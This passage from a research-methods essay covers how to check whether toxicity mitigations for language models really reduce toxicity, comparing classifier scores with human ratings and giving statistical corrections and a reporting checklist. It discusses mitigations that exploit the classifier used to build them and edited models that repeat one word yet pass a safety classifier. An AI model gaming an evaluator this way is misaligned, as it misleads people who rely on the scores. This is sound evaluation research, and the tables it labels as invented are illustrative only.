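| Unmitigated | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Strictest data filter | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Output filter | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Both filters | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| PPLM | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Perspective's correlation with the raters fell sharply under the two filters, but not under PPLM or all three mitigations combined, so stronger mitigation didn't always come with weaker agreement. The output filter was built using BERT, with Perspective held out, but BERT's scores still agreed better with the raters' scores, so a held-out evaluator is not necessarily the more accurate one.

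The share of a classifier's flags that are false positives also grows partly because toxic text becomes rarer, which would raise that share even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same.

These false positives made the mitigated models look more toxic than they were. The main worry about construction classifiers is the opposite, that a mitigation will cause them to miss toxicity. The study was less suited to finding missed toxicity, because only 105 of the 300 texts for each version came from the lowest quarter of the score range, where most of a strongly mitigated model's output would fall. Even if none of those 105 had been toxic, the true rate in that range could have been nearly 3%.

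### Closer agreement in a later study

In 2022, Wang, Ping and colleagues found in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* that people mostly agreed with Perspective's toxicity scores. They tested models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters. Their mitigation, SGEAT, has a model write 100,000 documents, keeps the half that Perspective scores as least toxic, and continues training the model on that half. They therefore used Perspective both to build SGEAT and to evaluate it.

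For the human check, they took 300 prompts and 19 models, including unmitigated ones. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, and five crowd workers rated the one with the highest Perspective score. Across the 19 models, average human ratings and average Perspective scores had a correlation of 0.97. The results for the model with 1.3 billion parameters show what this means for the size of the reductions:

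| Mitigation | Perspective score | Human rating | Fall in Perspective score | Fall in human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.44 | | |
| Training on low-scoring web text | 0.47 | 0.38 | 18% | 14% |
| SGEAT | 0.43 | 0.36 | 25% | 18% |
| DExperts | 0.31 | 0.28 | 46% | 36% |
| SGEAT and DExperts | 0.27 | 0.25 | 53% | 43% |

The raters ranked the mitigations in the same order as Perspective did, but by their ratings each reduction in toxicity was only about three quarters to four fifths as large as Perspective measured. The correlation can still be 0.97 because correlation doesn't depend on the two scales matching.

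The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The correlation of 0.97 is between averages for whole models, and Welbl and colleagues also found that such averages rose and fell together. Their low correlations are for individual texts, where errors don't average out.

The mitigations also differed in strength. The model still wrote at least one toxic continuation for 37% of prompts with SGEAT alone and for 14% with DExperts added, so plenty of toxic text remained for Perspective to flag correctly. With the strongest combination in the 2021 study, however, only three of the sampled texts scored 0.75 or more.

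The choice of texts may also have favoured agreement. Wang and colleagues showed raters only the continuation that Perspective had scored highest. If Perspective gave a low score to a toxic text among the other 24, raters never saw it. So although the design is a good check on high scores, it is a weak check on low ones.

*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found a problem that toxicity ratings alone would miss. The researchers studied mitigations that edit a model's weights so that it refuses particular harmful requests. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify responses as safe or unsafe, which is a different label from toxic.

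But some edited models answered with one word repeated over and over, which the classifier accepted as safe even though it wasn't useful. Dong and colleagues call this "pseudo-detoxification". It is another reason to have people rate fluency separately.

### Costs that a biased evaluator misses

Human ratings can also expose damage that shows up as progress in a toxicity score. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four mitigations to a medium-sized GPT-2. They fine-tuned it on non-toxic comments, steered it with PPLM, steered it with a second language model (GeDi), and filtered its output by keeping the least toxic of ten attempts. All four relied on training data from Civil Comments.

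The researchers measured perplexity on harmless tweets, including some in African-American English, some in what they call White-Aligned English, and some that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the tweets in White-Aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on those that mentioned minority identities. Perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English for the unmitigated model, and almost 400 times as high with GeDi at full strength.

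Crowd workers then compared the mitigated models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2 on 100 prompts, half in African-American English and half in White-Aligned English. They judged the continuations less toxic with every mitigation but usually worse in other ways, and the decline was greater for the African-American English prompts. Raters preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic half as often for those prompts as for the White-Aligned English ones.

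Xu and colleagues trace the problem to two flaws in the labels. Crowd workers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so the names of those groups appear often in toxic examples. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity, and a mitigation built from it steers the model away from both.

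An evaluator with the same flaws will reward this avoidance. In Welbl and colleagues' data, Perspective scored 27.9% of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% in White-Aligned English. If the two sets of tweets were equally toxic, a model could cut the share of its text scoring above 0.5 by 45% by switching from the first dialect to the second, without becoming any less toxic.

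The human ratings didn't show the gap between dialects that appeared in Perspective's scores. After the strictest data filter, the model's toxic rate as measured by Perspective was 0.22 for prompts in African-American English and 0.14 for prompts in White-Aligned English. The average human ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, respectively. There were only 100 texts for each combination of model and dialect, so the human ratings rule out a large difference between dialects but not a small one.

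Perplexity doesn't always reveal the damage either. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by more than

−(ln ε)/n.

If a filter rejected texts about female actors all but once in 100 million times, the model would almost never produce such a text, yet the loss per token on a 100-token example would rise by at most 0.18. A test therefore needs prompts in several dialects and about several groups, with people judging whether the continuations are relevant and fluent.

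The size of the damage depends on the mitigation. Wang and colleagues found that SGEAT raised perplexity by about 10% on sentences about Hispanic Americans and 9% on sentences about European Americans, with no noticeable difference between male and female actors. Xu and colleagues found much greater damage in their tests, though some of it may have come from training on news comments and testing on tweets.

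### Estimating the true rate

Researchers can't label every output, but they can label a sample of the outputs that an evaluator flagged and a separate sample of those it didn't. Let W be the share of outputs that the evaluator flags, a the toxic share among the labelled flagged outputs, and b the toxic share among the labelled unflagged ones. The estimated toxic share of all outputs is

p = Wa + (1 − W)b.

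In this invented example, each version of a model writes 1,000 outputs, one for each prompt, and people label 400 of them.

| | Unmitigated | Mitigated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the evaluator | 400 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Toxic among labelled flagged outputs | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Toxic among labelled unflagged outputs | 12 of 300 | 45 of 300 |
| Estimated toxic share | 38.4% | 19.5% |
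| 95% interval | 34.6% to 42.2% | 15.6% to 23.4% |

For the unmitigated model, the estimate is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.384. For the mitigated model, it is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.195. The evaluator's flags fall by 75%, from 400 to 100, but the estimate based on the labels falls by 49%.

The intervals come from the standard error. If people label m flagged and n unflagged outputs out of N in total, the standard error is the square root of

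W²a(1 − a)/m + (1 − W)²b(1 − b)/n + W(1 − W)(a − b)²/N.

The first two terms account for the limited number of labels, and the third accounts for the N outputs being only a sample of what the model could write. The standard errors are 1.9 percentage points before the mitigation and 2.0 after it. If the two sets of outputs are independent, the 95% interval for the relative reduction runs from about 37% to 59%. Toxicity clearly fell, but by less than the evaluator reported.

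Labelling only the flagged outputs would have made the result worse, because it would have corrected the false positives but not the missed toxic texts. The estimated toxicity rate would have fallen from 36% to 6%, a relative reduction of 83%. In the mitigated set, an estimated 135 of the 195 toxic outputs are unflagged. Unflagged outputs also account for about nine tenths of the squared standard error, so extra labels are most useful there.

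When toxicity is rare, a sample of 300 unflagged outputs may contain no toxic text even if the true rate is about 1%. Dividing the unflagged outputs into those with low and middling scores, and labelling more of the middling ones, can help. But some texts with very low scores need labels too, because a mitigation that exploits a classifier would lead to toxic text with very low scores.

The labels also show how the evaluator's errors changed. Before the mitigation, it flagged 360 of an estimated 384 toxic outputs, for a sensitivity of 94%. Afterwards it flagged 60 of 195, or 31%. The false-positive rate hardly moved, from 6.5% to 5.0%. (These figures scale the labelled samples up to all 1,000 outputs. In the raw labels for the mitigated model, 60 of 105 toxic outputs are flagged, which would wrongly suggest a sensitivity of 57%.)

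If the classifier used to build the mitigation and a held-out evaluator both score the human-labelled outputs, the labels can show how often both miss the same toxic texts. Agreement between the two classifiers can't show this covariance in their errors.

### Statistical corrections

The Rogan-Gladen correction from the section on agreement, p = (q − f)/(s − f), recovers the true toxic share p from the flagged share q if the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f are right for the outputs in question. With the mitigated outputs' own error rates, it gives their correct toxic share, 19.5%. With the rates from before the mitigation, it gives (0.10 − 0.065)/(0.94 − 0.065), or 4%. The reduction then appears to be 90%, even further from the truth than the evaluator's uncorrected 75%, which was already too high. Correcting with outdated error rates can therefore give a less accurate result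 than not correcting at all.

Prediction-powered inference takes the evaluator's average over a large set of outputs and adds the average difference, human labels minus evaluator labels, in a small random sample of those outputs. It doesn't require separate estimates of s and f. Suppose an evaluator flags 10% of 10,000 mitigated outputs. In a random sample of 400, people label 20% toxic and the evaluator flags 11%. The evaluator's rate is 9 points too low on the sample, so the estimate for the whole set is 19%.

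This works however biased the evaluator is, as long as the human labels are right and the labelled outputs are a random sample of the mitigated ones. If the researchers deliberately include more flagged outputs, they have to weight the labels accordingly. When the evaluator is poor, the basic version can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. An extension called PPI++ deals with this by giving the evaluator's labels an adjustable weight.

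The constrained likelihood method that Shen and colleagues proposed in April 2026 estimates p, s and f together. It uses a random sample with both human and evaluator labels, and a much larger set with evaluator labels only. The values of p, s and f determine the probability of each kind of result. For example, an output is toxic and flagged with probability sp, and toxic but missed with probability (1 − s)p. The method finds the values that make the observed counts most likely, while keeping s and f within limits calculated from the human-labelled sample.

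The limits are 75% credible intervals, ranges with a 75% chance of containing the true value given the labels and a flat starting assumption. If people find 78 toxic outputs in a sample and the evaluator flagged 24 of them, the method restricts s to between about 25% and 37%. This prevents implausible estimates of the error rates when labels are scarce.

The trade-off is some bias, since the true value will sometimes fall outside the limits. Shen and colleagues analyse a simpler version that fixes s and f at single values. If those values are slightly wrong, the estimate stays biased however much data the researchers collect. Errors in f matter most when toxicity is rare. If 2% of outputs are toxic, an error in f shifts the estimate 49 times as much as an equal error in s.

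The method also assumes that each label is either toxic or non-toxic, that outputs are independent, and that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same version of the model. A mitigation test therefore needs one labelled sample from before the mitigation and another from after it. Pooling the two samples would give a single estimate of s and f, although their values may differ between the two versions.

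In their tests, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of competing methods. A version that estimates error rates separately for different levels of the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few labels. One test used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge to estimate how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses. None of the tests compared a model before and after a mitigation.

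No correction can extract much information from an evaluator whose labels no longer track toxicity. Shen and colleagues give formulas for how much an unlimited supply of evaluator labels helps when s and f have to be estimated from the human labels. With PPI++ and with their own method without the limits, the evaluator labels reduce the variance of the estimate by a fraction ρ², the squared correlation between evaluator and human labels. In the worked example, ρ² is 0.75 before the mitigation and 0.12 after it. With a random sample of 400 human labels, using the evaluator is therefore equivalent to adding about 1,200 human labels before the mitigation, but only about 50 after it.

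### When raters disagree

One objection to relying on human ratings is that people disagree about what is toxic. In the 2021 study, agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 for the unmitigated model and 0.48 across all versions. Welbl and colleagues call this fair agreement and comparable to earlier work. Raters were unsure how to treat sarcasm, news reports about violence, quotations of toxic text, rudeness towards hateful groups such as Nazis, and text that only partly made sense.

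More specific questions can produce better agreement. In *AraDetox* (2026), three native Arabic speakers checked language models' rewrites of offensive posts, without knowing that a model had written them. They agreed 96% of the time on whether the offence was gone, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80. Kappa ranged from 0.72 to 0.80 across all the questions. Checking a rewrite for a known offence is probably easier than judging a continuation from scratch, so these figures don't show that the Arabic raters were better.

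If raters disagree at random, the noise widens the intervals, and occasional false alarms make the relative reduction in toxicity look somewhat too small. If they disagree about a whole category, such as quotations of toxic text, and the mitigation changes how often the model writes it, the result depends on whose view the study adopts. Researchers can ask raters about such categories separately and report the reduction with and without them.

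Researchers also have to decide how to combine ratings. If one of three raters calls a text toxic, the text scores 0.33 by average, 0 by majority vote, and 1 if a single toxic rating is enough. Welbl and colleagues used the average, after discarding the roughly 1% of ratings marked "not sure". With a fixed number of ratings, researchers can estimate an average rate more precisely by having one person rate each text than by having three people rate each of a third as many texts. But they need several raters for some texts to measure agreement.

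Written instructions settle some disputes in advance. Welbl and colleagues told raters to judge only the continuation, but in the context of the prompt. If a prompt says that poor people don't deserve to live and the continuation is "in nice houses", the continuation counts as toxic. A classifier that receives only those three words has nothing toxic to detect, so people and classifiers sometimes disagree because they were given different text.

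The instructions given to human raters can also carry over the assumptions of the classifier used to build a mitigation, as in the human evaluation of AurA. Welbl et al. and Wang et al. both adapted their instructions from Jigsaw's, so their raters were less likely to find harms that Jigsaw's definition leaves out.

The choice of raters matters for the same reason. If crowd workers mistook African-American English for toxic language when they labelled the training data, new crowd workers may make the same mistake. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions didn't alert raters to dialect. They defend this by arguing that a language model has no identity, so it shouldn't use slurs that members of a group have reclaimed.

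Few papers describe their raters in much detail, but *ToxiREX* (2026), a multilingual dataset of toxic comments, lists each annotator's age, gender, country, native language, political leaning, religion, sexuality and experience of being targeted by toxic language. Many were undergraduates studying artificial intelligence, and most reported little or no experience of being targeted. Readers can take that into account when they interpret the labels. The number of rated texts also affects how precise the results are. The human evaluation for *CausalDetox* covered 60 outputs. If 20% of them were toxic, the 95% interval would extend about 10 percentage points on either side.

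Rating toxic text can also harm the raters. In Welbl and colleagues' survey, 62% of annotators said at some point that the task affected their well-being more than similar work without toxic language. The researchers let people opt out or switch tasks, and kept texts scoring above 0.5 to at most 30% of the total. Such a cap limits how many flagged outputs each person can label, so a study that needs more flagged outputs labeled has to recruit more raters or mix in more harmless text.

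## Interpreting and reporting a held-out result

A finished test gives each evaluator's scores before and after the mitigation, and sometimes human ratings. Most patterns in these results have more than one explanation, and choosing between them usually takes another test.

| Result | Competing explanations | Test that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| All evaluators show a similar reduction | Toxicity fell. Or the evaluators share errors that the mitigation exploits. Or the text became bland or broken | Human labels for toxicity and relevance, including on unflagged outputs |
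| The held-out evaluator shows a smaller reduction | The mitigation exploited the construction classifier. Or the held-out evaluator has more false positives, another threshold or another construct | Both evaluators' sensitivity and false-positive rate, measured before and after the mitigation |
| The held-out evaluator shows no reduction | Toxicity didn't fall. Or the evaluator can't recognise toxicity in this kind of text, or doesn't count the kind that fell | The evaluator's accuracy on labelled outputs from the unmitigated model, then human ratings of both versions |
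| A related evaluator shows a reduction and an unrelated one doesn't | The related evaluator shares the construction classifier's errors. Or the unrelated one is inaccurate or measures something else | Human labels on the outputs where the two disagree |
| All classifiers show a reduction and human ratings don't | The classifiers share an error. Or there are too few ratings, or the raters saw more context or used a wider definition | More ratings, with the same text and definition for people and classifiers |
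| The ranking of methods changes | An evaluator favours a method that shares its sources. Or the gap is within the noise, the methods differ in fluency, or the scores come from different dates | Fresh scores for every method at matched fluency, with an interval for each gap |

### When the held-out reduction is smaller

Suppose the construction classifier shows a 50% reduction and the held-out evaluator shows 32%. This could be over-optimisation, but false positives alone can produce the same gap. If toxicity falls by a fraction r and an evaluator's error rates don't change, the share it flags falls by

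r(1 − f/q₀),

where f is its false-positive rate and q₀ is the share it flagged before the mitigation. Say the construction classifier flagged 40% of outputs with f = 0.05, and the held-out evaluator flagged 45% with f = 0.20. If toxicity really falls by 57%, the formula gives reductions of 50% and 32%. The transfer ratio is 0.63, although the mitigation exploited nothing.

A different threshold or construct can open the same kind of gap, as earlier examples showed.

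One way to look for over-optimisation is to run the mitigation at several strengths. If both evaluators' error rates stay fixed, r cancels out and the transfer ratio is the same at every strength. If the mitigation increasingly exploits the construction classifier, the ratio should fall as the strength goes up. It could also fall because a stronger mitigation removes different kinds of text, so human labels are still the better test. (The extra runs don't spoil the held-out evaluator as long as nobody uses them to choose a setting.)

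A classifier's error rates can also differ between the two models being compared, and then even the direction of the result may be wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models judge two other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but in the raw verdicts of the judge Mistral Large it came out 12.7 points behind. The judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate (Youden's J) was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's.

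Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the comparison worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind. A correction based on separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead three times too large. In a mitigation test, the two models are the unmitigated and mitigated versions, so the researcher should report J for each. Fiedler advises weakening the claim when J is low or differs between models, and warns against picking the most favourable estimate. Kim and colleagues also recommend calibrating each judge-model pair against true answers, because they found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves.

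### When the reductions are equal

An equal reduction on two evaluators may mean that toxicity fell, or only that both miss the toxic texts that remain.

The strength of a held-out result as evidence depends on how likely it would be if toxicity fell and how likely it would be if toxicity didn't fall. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that toxicity fell, and that a held-out evaluator would show a similar reduction 95% of the time if it did. An evaluator that shares its labels with the construction classifier might show the same reduction 70% of the time even if toxicity didn't fall, so the result would raise the reader's confidence from 50% to only 58%. If an unrelated evaluator would show that reduction only 10% of the time when toxicity didn't fall, the reader's confidence would rise to 90%.

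Adding more evaluators helps less than their number suggests. If k evaluators have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026)) measured a correlation of 0.391 for a panel of nine language models, which makes them worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

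In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The error correlation was 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their training seed and averaged 0.24 between different models, so using a different model reduced the correlation but left much of it in place. At a correlation of 0.24, no number of judges would provide more evidence than about four independent ones. These figures may overstate the evidence in a mitigation test, because optimisation can move a model's output towards errors that its evaluators share.

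If a related evaluator shows a reduction and an unrelated one doesn't, the most useful texts for people to label are the mitigated outputs that only the unrelated evaluator flagged. If they label 80 out of 100 as toxic, the related evaluator is missing real toxicity. If they label only 10 as toxic, most of those flags are false alarms.

### When people or rankings disagree

If human ratings show no improvement, there may be too few of them to detect one. With 60 rated outputs from each version, a fall from 30% toxic to 18% has a 95% interval that runs from a 27-point improvement to a 3-point deterioration. But if the sample is large, and the raters judged the same text as the classifiers under the same definition of toxicity, their ratings should outweigh the classifiers' scores, because toxicity depends on how readers judge a text and the classifiers are only a cheaper way to predict those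 judgements.

A change in ranking needs no explanation if the gap between the methods was within the noise. A larger change can occur because the texts were scored at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored several mitigations with a later version of Perspective, UDDIA's toxicity score dropped sharply, but UDDIA looked worse relative to the other methods than before, and DAPT looked better. The texts were the same, so the mitigations caused neither change.

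### What each level of evidence supports

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, distinguish between a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, and a construct, which they can't. A model's score on a set of algebra questions is a criterion, and its ability to reason is a construct. The wider the gap between what researchers measured and what they claim, the more evidence they need. A classifier's score on a set of outputs is a criterion, and toxicity is a construct.

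Each row of this table adds to the evidence in the rows above it.

| Evidence | Wording it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the construction classifier | "The mitigation lowers scores on the classifier used to build it" | Whether it only exploits that classifier |
| A second classifier trained on the same labels | "It also lowers scores on a second classifier trained on the same labels" | Mistakes and gaps in the labels |
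| A valid classifier with different texts, labellers and definition | "It also lowers scores on a classifier with separate training sources" | Errors common to all classifiers, and damage to the text |
| Human labels on outputs from both versions | "On these prompts, the mitigated model writes fewer outputs that human raters call toxic" | Other prompts, and harms outside the raters' definition |
| Several evaluators with different sources, and human labels on mitigated text from new prompts | "The reduction generalises robustly across evaluators and prompts" | Other models and languages, unless the test included them |

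A claim of "robust generalisation" needs everything in the last row. A single unrelated evaluator may be invalid, so there should be several. Human labels have to cover mitigated text because the mitigation may have changed the classifiers' error rates. The prompts must not have been used to build or tune the mitigation, and should preferably come from a different source.

Papers often claim more than their evaluations support. Beniwal and Singh write that using two different guard models "enables robust verification" of toxicity reductions, but the guards did not have separate sources, were not held out, and often disagreed. *CausalDetox* reports that a mitigation derived from one dataset, ToxiGen, lowered toxicity scores on another, Implicit Hate, which is good evidence that the mitigation transfers to new prompts. The paper also concludes that its fine-tuning "successfully unlearns generalizable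 toxic concepts". That is a claim about toxicity as a construct, and it would need evidence from different evaluators and from people.

A human check by Dong and colleagues is an example of stronger evidence, although it measured unsafe responses instead of toxic ones. Two annotators labelled Qwen2-7B's English responses from before and after an edit to its weights. They found 88 unsafe responses before the edit and 3 after, while the automatic classifier found 84 and 7, so the reduction was slightly larger by the annotators' count than by the classifier's.

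Dong and colleagues also cite the 96% agreement between annotators and the classifier after the edit. That figure means less, because a classifier that called every response safe would have agreed with the annotators at least as often. They ran the check on the model whose output had degenerated least, so it is weak evidence about models that answered with one repeated word.

Even a well-supported claim about a mitigation should name the model, the language and the kind of prompts tested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as evidence about one specific configuration, though it was written for trials that measure how AI affects people's performance.

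### A reporting checklist

The next two tables report an invented test in which Classifier A supplied the reward for fine-tuning a model. Classifiers B and C and a group of human raters then evaluated the fine-tuned model.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sources of the mitigation | Scores from A, which learned from Jigsaw's comments. A and perplexity decided the settings |
| Sources of the evaluators | B learned from Jigsaw's comments. C learned from tweets with other labellers and another definition |
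| Separation | B: different model, same labels. C: different texts, labellers and definition |
| Versions and dates | Exact version of each classifier's weights. All texts scored on 14 September 2026 |
| Thresholds | Set beforehand for a 5% false-positive rate on 500 labelled outputs from the unmitigated model |
| Prompts | 2,000 that played no part in development, with one continuation each |
| Human labels | 400 outputs from each version: 100 that C flagged and 300 that it didn't |
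| Fluency | Perplexity rose from 24 to 27. Raters found 91% of outputs relevant before and 88% after |
| Looks at held-out scores | B four times during development, so it was not fully held out. C once, after the freeze |
| Results that did not transfer | On 200 prompts about religion, C flagged 21% before and 20% after |

| Evaluator | Share toxic | Reduction (95% interval) | Mean score | Reduction (95% interval) |
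|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 27.5% → 12.2% | 56% (49% to 61%) | 0.31 → 0.17 | 45% (40% to 50%) |
| Classifier B | 27.0% → 14.0% | 48% (41% to 54%) | 0.30 → 0.18 | 40% (35% to 45%) |
| Classifier C | 26.9% → 18.1% | 33% (24% to 40%) | 0.29 → 0.21 | 28% (22% to 33%) |
| Human raters | 30.0% → 18.2% | 39% (27% to 50%) | | |

These results give good reason to suspect over-optimisation. If toxicity fell by 39% and the classifiers' error rates stayed fixed, the formula from earlier in this section predicts a 32% reduction on both A and C. C shows a 33% reduction but A shows 56%, so A probably misses a larger share of toxic text than it used to. B's result is closer to A's than to C's, as expected, because A and B share labels.

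The intervals should account for every important source of random variation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for computing intervals that reflect the limited numbers of both test outputs and human labels. The human interval in the table also reflects both, which is partly why it is the widest.

Reporting the average toxicity score alongside the toxic rate (the share of outputs scoring above a threshold) protects against an unlucky or convenient choice of threshold. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), which steers models through features of their internal activations, uses average toxicity as its main measure because the usual threshold of 0.5 is subjective. It also reports the toxic rate, and its steering methods do best on both measures.

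Average fluency can hide damage to the outputs that the mitigation changed most. In the human evaluation of AurA, Suau and colleagues found that coherence dropped more often in the continuations that had become less toxic. Researchers could therefore report fluency separately for those outputs.

The number of looks matters because a held-out test can become less reliable with repeated use. *ufakzeka-karar* (2026) reports an example from a Turkish model for moderation and customer support. After scoring the first version, the developers added training data aimed at its errors on the test set. The new data included the four customer-support questions they had held out, so they state that customer support "is no longer a generalisation test". They then committed in writing to a procedure for the third version before starting on it.

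A completed checklist gives readers enough detail to notice problems with a test, but it doesn't make the test valid. A researcher could fill in every row for a Danish classifier that scores English text, and the results would still be hard to interpret. Salaudeen and colleagues point out more generally that no single checklist can settle questions of validity.

It also makes overstated claims easier to correct. The developers of the invented mitigation might have written:

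> Our method removes more than half of a model's toxicity, and two independent classifiers confirm that it generalises robustly.

The evidence supports this instead:

> On 2,000 new English prompts, people labeled 30% of outputs toxic before the mitigation and 18% after it, a reduction of 39% (95% interval 27% to 50%). A classifier with separate training sources measured a 33% reduction. The classifier used to build the mitigation measured a 56% reduction, which probably overstates the effect. Prompts about religion showed no clear improvement.

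### Requirements for the evaluation tool

A researcher can complete such a checklist only if the developers have published enough about the evaluator. Hartmann and colleagues use the failures they found to derive ten requirements for a successor to Perspective.

Every result should be tied to a citable version of the toxicity classifier, and the classifier's developers should state what it measures and where that no longer holds. The classifier should accept context as input, such as who is speaking and who the target is. Its scores should reflect how much people agree about whether a text is toxic, and its developers should report its accuracy separately for each language.

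The other five concern governance. The tool should be open-source and independent of any company, with public weights, training data and annotation instructions. Affected communities should help define toxicity, outside auditors should check the tool continuously, and several institutions should fund it so that no single funder can shut it down.

The checklist and these requirements fit together closely on versions and constructs. Hartmann and colleagues judge that no available classifier meets both requirements, so for now researchers have to supply the missing information themselves. For example, whoever writes a guard model's policy prompt chooses the definition of toxicity, and researchers rarely track versions of their prompts. They could follow the example of EleutherAI's evaluation software, where each task has a version number. Contributors raise the number and explain the change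 whenever it affects results.

"Independence" means different things in the two lists. Hartmann and colleagues mainly mean independence from a company, though they add that no tool should both label training data and grade the models built from it. A test can meet both conditions even when the two classifiers' errors are strongly correlated. For instance, testing a Perspective-built mitigation with Detoxify meets both conditions, even though the two classifiers share training labels. Conversely, a company's classifier could be a good held-out evaluator if it learned from unrelated labels and its version stayed fixed.

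The ten requirements are proposals, and Hartmann and colleagues haven't tested a tool built to meet them. The requirements also apply to the tool in general, so even a tool that met all ten would need new human labels for each mitigation.

### A cheaper minimum

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommended practices for AI evaluation from 52 studies, more than a small team can follow. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to weigh thoroughness against cost. Its guidance leaves open whether cheaper versions are acceptable, but says that people should check automated scores on a representative sample.

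Much of the checklist takes almost no work, because a team already knows, or can look up, its training sources, versions, thresholds, number of looks and failed results. Leaving these out saves a few minutes of writing and may hide the main weakness of the test. Extra evaluators, extra models and human labels are expensive, so a team can economise on those instead.

A reasonable minimum is one valid evaluator trained on different sources, run once on saved outputs from both versions of the model, plus human labels on 200 random outputs from each version. At 30 seconds per text, 400 labels take a little over three hours. If the share labelled toxic fell from 30% to 18%, the 95% interval for the drop would run from about 4 to 20 percentage points. With only 50 labels per version, the interval would include zero. One person can do most of the labelling, without knowing which version produced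 each text, but a second person should label some of the same outputs to measure agreement.

A team can also save effort by running the second evaluator on only part of the results. *Breaking Bad Tokens* scored its outputs with Detoxify and checked one randomly chosen configuration with Perspective. Choosing at random prevents a team from picking its most flattering result, but a check on one configuration can't confirm a ranking of several methods. A classifier trained on labels other than Jigsaw's would also have been more informative than Perspective, for about the same effort.
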